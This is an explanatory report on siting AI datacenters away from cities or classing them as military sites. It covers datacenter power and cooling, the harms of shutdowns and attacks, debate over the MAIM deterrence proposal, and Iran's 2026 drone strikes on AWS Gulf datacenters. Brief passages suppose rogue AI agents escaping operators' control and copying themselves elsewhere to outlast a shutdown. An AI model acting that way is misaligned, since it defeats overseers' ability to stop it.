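# Should AI datacenters be built away from cities or classed as military facilities?

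## What an AI datacenter is and whom its loss can hurt

An AI datacenter is a building or campus that houses specialised computer chips and their power and cooling equipment. Companies use it to train artificial intelligence (AI) models or run them for users. The largest use about as much electricity as a city. An operator may have to switch one off in an emergency, and a hostile state may sabotage or bomb one, so researchers and officials have begun to ask who would get hurt and how to limit the damage. Some propose building AI datacenters far from cities. Others would treat them as military facilities, meaning sites that the armed forces own, control or guard. Judging either idea requires knowing what a datacenter contains and who relies on it, because most of the people who depend on one live nowhere near it.

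### Inside a large campus

In late November 2026, the largest AI datacenter known to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry through satellite images and building permits, was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. It belongs to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Epoch AI estimated its IT power, the electricity that its computing hardware can draw, at 1,246 megawatts (MW) and its computing capacity as equal to roughly 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Cooling and other overheads typically add 20 to 50 percent to the power figure. Average consumption is usually 60 to 80 percent of capacity, which would be about 750 to 1,000 MW for the computers at Colossus 2. For comparison, the city of San Diego averages about 800 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. All such datacenter figures are estimates, and about one in five is off by more than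 a factor of 1.4. They also go out of date quickly, since the record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

The chips sit in racks, cabinets a little over two metres tall. A current Nvidia rack holds 72 chips and uses more than 100 kilowatts, as much as 100 American homes, while a rack in an ordinary datacenter commonly uses about 10, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Air can't carry off that much heat, so a liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, which takes it outside to fans or cooling towers. Microsoft's campus in Wisconsin has 172 of these fans, each 20 feet across, according to the company's *Inside the world’s most powerful AI datacenter*. A pump failure would stop the computing almost as surely as a power failure.

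An AI datacenter gets its power from the public grid through a substation, from plants that the company builds for itself, or often from both. Satellite pictures in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a profile of the Memphis campus, show gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi and a battery facility beside the main building. The older Colossus 1, also in Memphis, has 12 turbines totaling about 198 MW, 119 Tesla battery units totaling about 120 MW, and 300 MW from the grid, according to Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects.

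When the main supply fails, a conventional datacenter runs briefly on batteries and then on diesel generators. Plans for one of the datacenters that Amazon is building for the AI company Anthropic include 238 emergency diesel generators. Not every AI campus can ride out a blackout this way. Backup capacity is sometimes far below peak load, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes this as increasingly true of the largest sites. Microsoft's campus near Atlanta has no on-site generation or backup batteries for its AI chips. Microsoft explains in *Infinite scale* (2025) that it chose the site for its reliable grid supply, which it thinks can deliver 99.99 percent availability, or about 53 minutes of outage a year. Microsoft evidently considers a sudden stop of those chips tolerable, while a hospital would be unlikely to accept the same risk for its patient records.

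### What the chips are doing

Part of the explanation is probably that much of the work can wait. In training, a model learns patterns from a vast body of data. Training a recent leading model takes around 10^26 calculations (Ostrovsky, 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*), and hundreds of thousands of chips work on it together. Engineers save copies of the half-trained model as they go. If training is interrupted, they lose the work done since the last copy and a good deal of money, but no member of the public is waiting for an answer.

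Running a finished model, called inference, differs from training because a user is waiting for the answer. A single answer takes about 100 trillion calculations, so one training run takes roughly as many calculations as a trillion answers. Ordinary cloud services, such as websites, email and business software, consist of many small, unrelated jobs. A shop's payment system or a clinic's appointment book is typically a service of this kind and needs no AI chips.

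In practice these categories overlap. Microsoft built its Wisconsin campus both to train models and to run them, and put a separate storage and computing facility, five football fields long, next to the AI halls. David Mytton, who writes on datacenter energy, explains in *AI data center energy in 2026* that an AI agent breaks a task into many calls to a model, which conventional servers, databases and storage coordinate. He describes the AI chips as having become one component of a larger system that also includes queues and caches. Losing the AI hall would therefore stop the service even if its databases were intact, and losing the ordinary cloud may leave the AI chips idle.

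This complicates workload separation, which means keeping AI training, civilian services and military computing in different facilities so that one can stop without the others. A mixed-use datacenter does the opposite, serving civilian and military customers at once. Separation is possible in principle. Amazon runs an 18-building, 1,037 MW campus in New Carlisle, a small town in Indiana, and Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* lists Anthropic as the only user, though a single customer may still do several kinds of work there. Colossus 2 had three users in August 2026 (SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding-software company Cursor). Companies mostly have a commercial incentive to mix workloads because idle chips are expensive, and Microsoft advertises the freedom to move different AI jobs around its sites as an advantage of the design. Outsiders, including potential attackers, often can't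 find out who uses a given building. Epoch AI notes that the rental deals are frequently secret.

### Why anyone would stop one, and how

In a war, an enemy may strike a datacenter because the armed forces use it or because the economy does. Iran struck Amazon datacenters in the Gulf in March 2026, and Russian and Ukrainian strikes followed that autumn.

Even in peacetime, a state that fears a rival is about to gain a decisive lead in AI could try to cripple the rival's project with a cyberattack, by cutting the power, or in the extreme case with missiles. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is the idea that the threat of such sabotage deters every state from rushing to gain dominance. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar situation, which it calls Threat of Sabotage, and shows that it depends on narrow conditions. Security at the leading projects must be good enough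 to keep the technology away from non-state groups, yet weak enough for rival states to see one another's progress and interfere with it. The paper says that visibility and the scope for sabotage will probably be high while frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but warns that this could change.

A government might also want to shut down a datacenter because an AI system running in it has escaped its operators' control. *Infinite Potential*, an exercise by the American policy research institute RAND, rehearsed a similar scenario. Participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of the main needs that emerged was attribution, or working out who or what was behind the attack. This matters for shutdowns because a government can't tell which datacenter to stop without knowing where the agents are running.

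The remaining reason is to enforce an agreement. Suppose several states cap the size of training runs and inspectors find a campus over the limit. The agreement might then require the host country to shut the campus down, presumably with notice and with the operator's staff still on site.

That last case allows an orderly shutdown. Staff can save the training job, send users' requests to other sites, warn the grid operator and reduce the load in steps while the cooling keeps running. It is much less clear whether there would be time for this with an escaped AI system, because the system might copy itself elsewhere during a slow shutdown.

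A sudden loss of power skips all of those steps. Chips without backup power stop at once, users lose their connections, and the grid loses a customer that uses as much power as a city. But the machines mostly survive, and operators can usually restart them in hours or days.

Physical destruction adds fire and casualties, and the loss lasts far longer. Epoch AI estimates a datacenter's capital cost at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, about two thirds of it for computing hardware. Rebuilding also takes time. The first 16 buildings at New Carlisle took a year and ten months to go from early foundations to operation, and a country at war might struggle to buy replacement chips.

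### Three kinds of harm, and what distance does to them

Site harm is death, injury, fire, pollution or damage at or near the datacenter. Everyday operation can cause air pollution. Ostrovsky cites a 2025 analysis for *TIME* by University of Tennessee researchers, which found that nitrogen dioxide, a gas that can aggravate lung disease, spiked in Memphis neighbourhoods near Colossus 1 after gas turbines were installed. A blackout can also cause air pollution if the datacenter switches to diesel generators. In the United States, emitting more than 100 tons of pollutants in a year brings major permitting requirements, and Epoch AI calculates that a gigawatt of diesel generators could reach that amount within a few hours.

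Building datacenters away from cities could plausibly reduce site harm, because fewer people would be exposed to smoke or missiles. It would not protect the people who work there. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, had around 3,000 workers on site in July 2025, during construction. Ostrovsky points out that many datacenters are already far from densely populated areas.

Service harm falls on people anywhere who lose payments, health care, communications or other services that ran on the datacenter. A minor example is a shopper whose card is declined. The shopper may be a thousand miles from the failed building, so moving datacenters away from cities does almost nothing to prevent this harm. Running copies of a service in several places helps more. Cloud companies divide each region of their network into availability zones, which are separate groups of datacenters with their own power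 and cooling. The zones are far enough apart that one fire or flood shouldn't reach two of them, but close enough to keep their data in sync. If one zone fails, the others carry on. This helps only customers who have set up and paid for systems in more than one zone. It also protects better against accidents, which tend to strike one place at a time, than against an enemy, who can choose to strike several.

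Grid harm is disturbance of the electricity network when a very large user disconnects suddenly. Supply and demand on a grid have to match at every moment, so when a gigawatt of demand vanishes, power stations briefly produce too much, and voltage and frequency rise. A household may notice only a flicker of the lights, but if the swing is large enough, protective equipment can disconnect other users or power stations, which spreads the disturbance. Large training jobs strain the grid even without a disconnection, because thousands of chips speed up and slow down together. Microsoft's remedies include giving the chips extra work in quiet periods and storing energy on site.

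Datacenters use only about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity, but *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (Our World in Data, 2026) stresses how concentrated their demand is. This concentration makes a sudden disconnection dangerous. The danger depends on how much power a campus takes from the public network and how strong the network is at that point, not on the campus's distance from a city. A remote campus on a weak part of the grid might do more harm by disconnecting than one beside a city's large substations, and a campus that makes all its own power and has no grid connection would do none.

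### Location, status and protection

A datacenter's location, legal status and protection by its owner or government are separate choices, though people often treat them as one. In a conversation in Harvard Design Magazine's *Minimal Viable Project Architecture*, the researcher Kate Crawford speaks of datacenters becoming "militarized infrastructures". She then describes tight security that keeps researchers out. Guards and fences are a form of protection that civilian banks also have, so they don't give a datacenter military status.

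The availability of electricity is the biggest factor in where an AI datacenter is built. Users hardly notice how far away it is. Epoch AI estimates that a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York, while a language model takes about 10 seconds to write a typical long answer. Driverless cars and some games may need a closer datacenter, but most AI work can technically be done at any remote site with enough electricity.

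Two bodies of law determine a datacenter's status. Under domestic law, a government can make it a military facility, or leave it civilian and list it as critical national infrastructure, which brings special protection or duties. Under the law of war, a datacenter is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and its loss would give the attacker a definite military advantage. Its domestic label doesn't by itself settle that, so a civilian datacenter can be a lawful target.

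Protection covers guards, air defences and hardening, which means building a site to withstand attack, for example with blast-resistant concrete or underground halls. Most large AI campuses cannot be kept secret, because their cooling equipment, rows of generators and substations make them recognisable in satellite images. Dispersal, which means splitting computing capacity among distant sites, is a choice of location that also serves as protection. Microsoft has linked its Atlanta and Wisconsin campuses so that large training jobs can use more than one site. An attacker would have to hit both to destroy all the chips, but a job that spans both might stall if either goes offline. Epoch AI counts the extra points of failure among the drawbacks of training across several datacenters.

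## The 2025 proposal to build AI datacenters far from cities

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, makes the main argument for putting AI datacenters in remote places. It also introduced the idea of MAIM. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper came out. The advice on location takes up only a few sentences of a much longer argument about why states might attack one another's AI projects, and there is little point in moving the buildings if states have no reason to attack.

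### Why a state might disable a rival's AI project

Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They think a state that had it alone could outpace everyone else in military research. They imagine it developing a cyberweapon that destroys a rival's critical infrastructure all at once, sensors that locate a rival's nuclear submarines, or a missile defence good enough to stop a nuclear counterattack. A nuclear power that can't strike back can't deter anyone, so a breakthrough of this sort could leave every other country at the mercy of one state, a situation they call a strategic monopoly.

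The paper warns that a small lead in AI could grow very quickly into a monopoly through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. In the paper's example, a developer runs 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a human. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year, and a rival that started a few months behind could end up years behind.

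The leading state might also lose control of its AI, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider highly likely if anyone attempts a recursion at full speed with today's safeguards. The rival has a reason to stop the project either way, because it would face domination by another state or an uncontrolled AI that threatens everyone. Promises wouldn't help much. Russia, for instance, would not be reassured by an American promise to use a superintelligence only for peaceful purposes, according to Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to the paper's critics. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a Time article by the original paper's three authors, reverses the usual roles and asks how the United States would respond if China took the lead and was close to a recursion.

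The paper cites a precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. The United States never did so, so the example is also evidence that states may hold back from such attacks.

Hendrycks and colleagues think a rival also has the means to act. Training a leading model takes an enormous facility, and nobody can currently defend an above-ground datacenter against hypersonic missiles. Burying the datacenter would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. It would also be difficult to cool and even harder to expand. Spies and hackers could still get in, and a rival could sabotage the site during the extra years of building. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that any state bidding for dominance should expect others to disable its project, and that this expectation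 will deter states from trying.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, separates the 2025 proposal's prediction that states will behave this way from its recommendation that they make the arrangement more stable. The advice to build datacenters far from cities is part of the recommendation, and is meant to limit the damage if someone carries out the threat.

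### From espionage to missiles

A state that wants to stop a rival's project has many options short of bombing it. Hendrycks and colleagues arrange them in order of severity, as an escalation ladder. They want the major powers to discuss the ladder in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. The first two columns below summarise their example, and the third adds what would change if the datacenter were far from a city.

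| Step | Examples | Would distance from a city reduce the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages, hacking their phones | No |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing a model, quietly degrading a training run, making chips fail more often | No |
| Overt cyberattack | Disabling a datacenter or a nearby power plant, deleting code | Very little |
| Physical attack | Striking a datacenter or its power plant | Yes, for people near the target |
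| Wider hostilities | Striking many datacenters, threatening targets unrelated to AI | Only near the datacenters |

The authors hope that states will stay on the lower steps. They say physical attacks are probably unnecessary and urge states to avoid them by developing better cyberattacks. Training runs are unpredictable even when nobody interferes, so engineers might mistake sabotage for an ordinary fault. A corrupted training run would waste the developer's time and money without hurting anyone nearby. An attack on a power plant is riskier because other customers may depend on the plant.

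Delaney adds more severe attacks, including the assassination of leading researchers and nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure. The most extreme is a set of nuclear explosions high above the United States, whose electromagnetic pulse would destroy electronics over a huge area. A remote site would offer no protection against that. Delaney thinks China, his example of the attacker, is much less likely to choose the severe options than the mild ones. The advice to build far from cities is therefore a precaution against the less likely attacks, which are also the ones that would kill people.

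### Missile silos as the model

During the Cold War, the superpowers placed missile silos and command facilities far from major cities. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to apply the same principle, which they call city avoidance, to large AI datacenters, so that an attack "would not put cities into the crossfire". They don't give a minimum distance in this passage, or a size above which a datacenter counts as large. They also don't suggest turning the sites into military facilities. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* lists city avoidance, clear escalation protocols and transparency as requirements for a stable MAIM arrangement.

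The broader comparison is with mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which two nuclear powers refrain from attacking because each could still destroy the other after being hit. MAD works only while both remain vulnerable, which is partly why the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues want a similar understanding that nobody will fortify AI datacenters, since even a rumour of fortification might make a rival fear a bid for dominance.

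Together, these recommendations call for datacenters that are far from people and easy to hit. Delaney writes that someone who favours MAIM should want remote datacenters, separate from critical military or civilian infrastructure, so that rivals can sabotage them "with less loss of life and lower escalation risk". The risk of escalation is also a reason to be wary of putting datacenters on military bases. If a missile hits a base, the government may feel that it has to respond as if to an attack on its armed forces, whatever the missile's target was.

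The analogy with missile silos is weaker for service harm, because banks and hospitals can depend on datacenters but don't depend on silos. Hendrycks and colleagues separately propose inspections to help rivals tell a dangerous AI project from a datacenter that only runs consumer services. They suggest that AI systems could eventually do the inspecting and report only whether a site complies, without revealing its secrets. Inspection would work best where each building is used for one kind of work. On a shared campus like Colossus 2, an inspector might find both dangerous training and harmless services, and a missile strike would stop both.

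Distance could also protect cities more with datacenters than it did with silos. Under MAD, the threat is retaliation against the whole country, so cities are in danger wherever the silos are. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that MAIM works by preemption instead, and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear development. The attacker wants to disable a particular project, and if it can do that by hitting a few isolated buildings, it does not need to hit a city.

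### When distance saves lives

Moving a datacenter away from a city lowers the number of people an attack would kill. It might also make an attack more likely, because a leader may find it easier to order a strike that kills few people. The expected number of deaths, which is the chance of an attack multiplied by the deaths it would cause, accounts for both effects.

This example uses hypothetical numbers. Suppose a datacenter near a city has a 1 percent chance of being attacked during its lifetime, and the attack would kill 500 people. Expected deaths are 0.01 × 500 = 5. Suppose a remote datacenter has a 4 percent chance of being attacked, and the attack would kill 10 people, most of them staff. Expected deaths are 0.04 × 10 = 0.4. The remote datacenter is four times as likely to be attacked, but its expected deaths are less than a tenth as high.

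The move divides the deaths per attack by 50, so it saves lives unless it also makes an attack more than 50 times as likely, in this example raising the chance from 1 percent to over 50 percent. For that to happen, the prospect of killing civilians would have to be almost the only thing holding the attacker back.

Moving a datacenter away from a city does not change the harm caused by lost services, and counting that harm narrows this margin a great deal. If S people die per attack because a hospital or an emergency line lost a service, expected deaths are 0.01 × (500 + S) near the city and 0.04 × (10 + S) at the remote site.

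| Service deaths per attack (S) | Expected deaths near a city | Expected deaths at a remote site | Increase in the chance of attack at which the two are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.4 | 50 times |
| 100 | 6 | 4.4 | 5.5 times |
| 200 | 7 | 8.4 | 3.3 times |
| 1,000 | 15 | 40.4 | 1.5 times |

With these numbers, the remote site is safer only while S is below about 153. Above that, the greater chance of losing the services outweighs the reduction in site harm.

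S should be close to zero for a campus that only trains models, but it could be large for one that runs hospital systems without a backup elsewhere. The case for remoteness is therefore much better for training sites, which are also what a rival worried about superintelligence would most want to destroy. For a mixed-use datacenter, moving the essential services elsewhere may save more lives than moving the building.

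The calculation also leaves out the risk that a strike starts a war. Suppose, again for illustration, that an attack near a city has one chance in a thousand of leading to a war that kills a million people. That adds 1,000 expected deaths per attack. If the risk were the same at the remote site, the totals would match the last row of the table, and the remote site would have more expected deaths. But an attack that kills 10 people may be less likely to start a war than one that kills 500. In this example, the remote site would have fewer expected deaths if its lower death toll cut the risk of war per attack by about two thirds. It is hard to know whether it would, and the answer affects the result more than the exact number of staff or neighbours.

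Nobody has a reliable figure for the chance of attack either. Delaney does estimate probabilities for the broader argument, assuming that the United States is ahead and China is the potential attacker. He thinks there is about a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone got superintelligence. If China does expect that, he thinks there is about a 60 percent chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage. If that happens too, he thinks there is about a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying all three gives roughly 25 percent. The first two imply a 42 percent chance of serious sabotage, but this covers everything from hacking to nuclear weapons, so a planner can't use it to estimate how likely a missile is to hit a particular building in Texas.

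### Whether remoteness invites attack, and whether cities protect

Delaney counts it as an advantage that remote sites are easier to sabotage. But a government may be more willing to carry out an attack that harms fewer people and causes less political backlash. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that people currently regard training AI as normal and firing missiles at datacenters as unacceptable. A few desert strikes that kill almost no one might weaken that norm.

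Supporters of MAIM could accept that remoteness makes a strike easier to order and still argue that it may lead to fewer strikes. A threat is more believable when a rival can carry it out easily, and a believable threat may persuade a state to stop before anyone attacks. This argument depends on the threatened state backing down, which is doubtful.

A more convincing reply, at least for attacks between nuclear powers, is that the risk of nuclear retaliation deters them more than civilian deaths at the site do. Wildeford and Delaney note that the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy review said the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A missile attack on American soil, even in an empty desert, would presumably be more dangerous still for the attacker. Delaney adds that China's long-range missiles don't seem to allow a strike that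 the United States would know to be non-nuclear. American commanders would have to consider that an approaching missile might be nuclear, wherever it was heading. These dangers would remain after a move, so a fiftyfold increase in the chance of attack seems very unlikely. A smaller increase is plausible, and the table shows that it can be enough when service harm is large.

Remoteness might also encourage less lethal sabotage. Delaney's examples include hiring criminals to cut fibre-optic cables or damage a datacenter's connection to the grid. A remote campus may have only a few such links, with long stretches to guard. Cutting them would probably kill nobody on site, but it would interrupt the services running there.

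If building a datacenter far from people makes an attack more likely, a government might reason that an enemy would hesitate to bomb one surrounded by apartment blocks. In the example above, the city site would have fewer expected deaths than the remote one if the nearby population reduced the chance of attack below 0.08 percent. At exactly 0.08 percent, the two sites would have the same expected deaths (0.0008 × 500 = 0.4).

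Building datacenters near cities so that the residents deter an attack is hard to defend morally. The residents would be shielding someone else's computers, mostly without knowing it, and they would be harmed if the deterrence failed. It would work worst against the enemies who care least about civilians, and those are the enemies the residents most need protection from. The law of war also requires states, as far as feasible, to avoid placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas. A company that builds near a city for the power supply is in a different position from a government that wants the residents there as protection, but the danger to the residents is the same.

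### Would the threat of sabotage deter anyone?

Most criticism of the paper concerns deterrence, not location. Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that make MAD work, and they think MAIM lacks four of them: a clear red line (everyone knows that a nuclear launch will bring a response), a victim who can see the attack coming, knowledge of who launched it, and a shared understanding of the situation. They think the other three are uncertain under MAIM: the victim's own weapons would survive, those weapons would almost certainly get through, and governments are unlikely to lose control of their weapons.

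Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this criticism holds MAIM to the wrong standard. They argue that a state that disables a dangerous project in advance doesn't need weapons that survive a first strike, and that the fear of sabotage can deter even if nobody finds out who did it. This is a fair reply on those two conditions, but it doesn't help with red lines or visibility, because a state still has to recognise the dangerous project in time.

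Progress in AI is gradual, so a developer could advance in many small steps without any one of them seeming to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose the intelligence recursion as a red line. David Abecassis, another critic, objects that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for a rival to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years, and that inspections could support earlier red lines. They also argue that a threat can work without an exact threshold. No state has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, even though the United States has never said exactly what would trigger retaliation. That is a reasonable point about vague threats, but the start of a recursion inside a company's datacenter may be harder to notice than a power cut.

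The critics also doubt that sabotage would delay a rival for long. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a developer can rebuild a destroyed datacenter or move its training elsewhere. An attacker that isn't confident of success and fears retaliation may prefer to accept the risk from the rival's AI. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the supply chain for advanced chips is fragile enough for powerful states to block it for months or years. Blocking it would slow recovery, but it would also be a much larger confrontation than disabling one campus.

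*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), raises another difficulty. It argues, in a passage Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that a state which gives up its AI project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. If so, the state might as well carry on and hope to avoid sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of sabotage would still be useful. The state would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research, and it might choose less dangerous methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it refused all negotiation and fortified its sites, other states would at least know its intentions. But most of these benefits amount to slowing a determined state down. To claim that MAIM would deter such a state, one must also assume that no state would pursue dominance regardless of the consequences.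 Hendrycks and Khoja believe this, but their critics have no particular reason to accept it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that works on the dangers of advanced AI, reaches a similarly negative verdict in *Refining MAIM*. The paper compares the proposal with established conditions for successful deterrence, such as a clearly communicated red line and a credible commitment to impose a penalty, and finds that MAIM in its current form doesn't meet them.

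Building datacenters far from cities matters when deterrence under MAIM fails, meaning that a state ignores the threat of sabotage and its rival carries it out. If the threat always persuaded states to stop, nobody would fire a missile and the location of the datacenters wouldn't matter for this purpose. Doubts about deterrence can therefore strengthen the case for distance. The exception is the doubt that anyone would dare to launch a physical attack. If nobody would, distance from cities adds very little protection against a rival state.

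### Many sites instead of one

All of this assumes that a particular datacenter is worth destroying. Wildeford and Delaney think that developers may be able to spread training over many facilities, which would make a project harder to find and stop. Delaney lists investment in distributed training among the policies for someone who prefers an American race for superintelligence to MAIM. He also gives the counterargument that AI computing is currently very centralised and relatively easy to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise say that leading projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in datacenters too large and hot to hide easily underground. A commenter defending the paper under Wildeford and Delaney's post suggests that states that value stability might agree to keep their computing centralised even if they no longer had to.

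Dispersal may discourage an attack, because hitting ten places is harder than hitting one, but it may also turn a limited attack into a much bigger one. On the paper's escalation ladder, a strike on a single datacenter is a physical attack, while a strike on many belongs to the final step, wider hostilities. If ten remote sites had 10 workers each, an attack on all of them might kill 100 people instead of 10. It might kill far more if the sites were on the edges of towns, so location still matters when datacenters are dispersed.

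Some RAND researchers would prefer to make AI computing harder to disable. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches humans across most kinds of work. They think this would help deter conflict without the United States trying to win the AI race or slow it down. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also favours resilience, together with mutual restraint and assurance, over threats of preventive war. Their approach conflicts with *Superintelligence Strategy*, which asks for datacenters to be left unfortified. It is compatible with building them away from cities, because a hardened datacenter can still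 be attacked and its fortifications wouldn't protect the people living nearby.

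## Iran's strikes on Amazon datacenters in the Gulf, March 2026

In the first days of March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three datacenters belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division, two in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and one in Bahrain. *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as apparently the first deliberate air attack on datacenters. Until then, estimates of how such an attack would affect civilians were mostly guesswork.

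Iran was retaliating, whereas MAIM assumes a state that attacks to hold back a rival's AI project. US and Israeli strikes had killed Iran's leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, on 28 February, as the technology news site The Stack reported, and Iran struck back at Israel and at Gulf states that host American bases. The datacenters were also ordinary cloud sites. Customers could run AI models there, but most of the more than 100 services that AWS listed as affected in the UAE were things like storage, databases and rented servers. The outages are therefore good evidence about general cloud datacenters but much weaker evidence about a campus that only trains models.

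### How the damage spread

AWS's UAE region had three availability zones. The times below come from AWS's public log, converted to UAE time.

| Time in the UAE | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March, 4:00 to 4:30 pm | Objects strike a datacenter in the first zone and start a fire |
| 2 March, 6:01 am | AWS confirms that customers can again move network addresses from dead servers to working ones |
| 2 March, 9:59 am | AWS reports new connection problems in the region |
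| 2 March, 10:46 am | AWS confirms that a second zone has lost power |
| 3 March, 4:19 am | AWS attributes the damage to drone strikes |
| 30 April | AWS tells customers that the region can't reliably run their applications and that recovery will take several months |
| 15 September | AWS announces that it can't restore data held only in the first zone |

Backup generators did not keep the first datacenter running because the fire department shut them off along with the main supply while it fought the fire. AWS then had to wait for permission to restore power. Water used on the fires did further damage, and AWS also reported structural damage and disrupted power delivery. In Bahrain, a drone landed close to the building and damaged AWS's equipment, though no drone hit the building itself. A zone there lost power on 2 March.

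Much of the equipment that keeps a datacenter running stands outdoors, where a small drone can reach it. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute, told the *Financial Times* that destroying some of the chillers can take a whole site offline. Kahn points out that the usual security measures, such as fences, cameras and guarded entrances, are meant to stop people on the ground.

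AWS's forecasts got steadily worse. On the first afternoon, it expected recovery to take several hours. The next day, it expected at least another day, because it had to repair buildings, cooling and power systems and make sure its staff could work safely. By the end of April, it expected recovery to take months, and in September it gave up on recovering the data in one zone.

### Why three zones weren't enough

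The design worked at first. When the first zone went down, AWS's main file-storage service carried on normally, and AWS reported that customers who had spread their applications across the zones were unaffected. Other customers waited longer for new servers to start in the two healthy zones, where demand had jumped. Faults in the network controls also stopped them from moving addresses away from failed servers until early the next morning. The next problems appeared about four hours later.

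Once the second zone lost power, the file-storage service began to fail, because AWS had built it to survive the loss of only one zone. Customers couldn't start new servers anywhere in the region, even in the third zone, where existing servers were still running. The website and command-line tools they needed to move out of the region were also largely unusable. By 3 March customers could save new files and read them back, but many older files would remain unavailable until AWS restored the damaged infrastructure.

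The two zones failed about 17 hours apart, according to AWS's log, although TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* describes their loss as simultaneous. AWS doesn't give the time of the second strike, but more than five hours after the first one it still described the other zones as working normally. The gap gave some customers time to react, but the region still ended up with both zones down at once because the first had not regained power when the second failed.

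Engineers plan zones on the assumption that they fail independently. Suppose each of three zones has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being down on any given day. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least two are down on the same day is 3p²(1 − p) + p³, where p is 0.001, which is about 3 in a million, or one day in roughly 900 years. Now suppose there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance each day that an enemy attacks and disables two zones. Such an attack would happen about once in 27 years, and the added risk would make a double failure more than 30 times as likely.

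AWS took less than six hours to fix an accidental fault in its Tokyo region on 11 November 2026. The fault mainly affected one of the region's three zones. Customers had trouble starting new servers and connecting to them, but existing servers kept running, and for much of the incident customers could start new ones in the other two zones. By contrast, over eight months after the strikes, AWS's status page still listed more than 100 services in the UAE as disrupted.

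AWS also took about 36 hours to tell customers publicly that drones had caused the damage. It first described a "localized power issue" and later mentioned "objects that struck the data center". On the first day it suggested that customers who needed to recover quickly restart in another zone or region. Moving to another zone is sensible after an ordinary fire but a poor choice during an air campaign, when that zone may be hit too.

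On 2 March, AWS also advised customers in Bahrain to use the region's unaffected zones or another region, according to a copy of its message on the outage tracker IsDown (2026). A second Bahrain zone failed in April, and the whole region went offline. By then AWS had been urging customers to leave, and most had done so, according to a Reuters report in The Times of Israel, *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*.

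Governments often require banks, health services and public bodies to keep their data inside the country, which makes it harder for them to move to another region. AWS advised customers to recover in other regions, "ideally in Europe", and later told them to consider their data residency requirements when choosing one. A UAE bank that couldn't send its records abroad would have had to rely on the surviving zone, find another company's datacenter in the country or ask its regulator for an exemption. AWS didn't say how many customers were in this position, so nobody outside the company can tell how much residency rules slowed recovery. The rules do make permanent loss more likely, because the data that AWS couldn't restore had no copy anywhere else.

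### What people lost

The outages quickly affected the public. Three large banks (Emirates NBD, First Abu Dhabi Bank and Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank) reported disruptions, as did the taxi and delivery app Careem, the payment companies Hubpay and Alaan, and the data company Snowflake, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. The article doesn't say how long each disruption lasted. They could have been shorter than the months AWS needed for repairs, since a company could resume service once it had restored its systems elsewhere.

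On 15 September, AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in the first UAE zone or only in the Bahrain region. A zone can contain several datacenters, so the loss may extend beyond the two buildings that some accounts suggest. In Bahrain, the damage had spread over several zones and exceeded what AWS had designed its services to withstand. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports that most customers had already moved before the announcement, using backups where they had them. AWS was still working on the other two UAE zones and now described both as affected, including the one that had kept running in March. Its public log doesn't explain what happened to that zone. AWS promised an update on Bahrain in early 2027.

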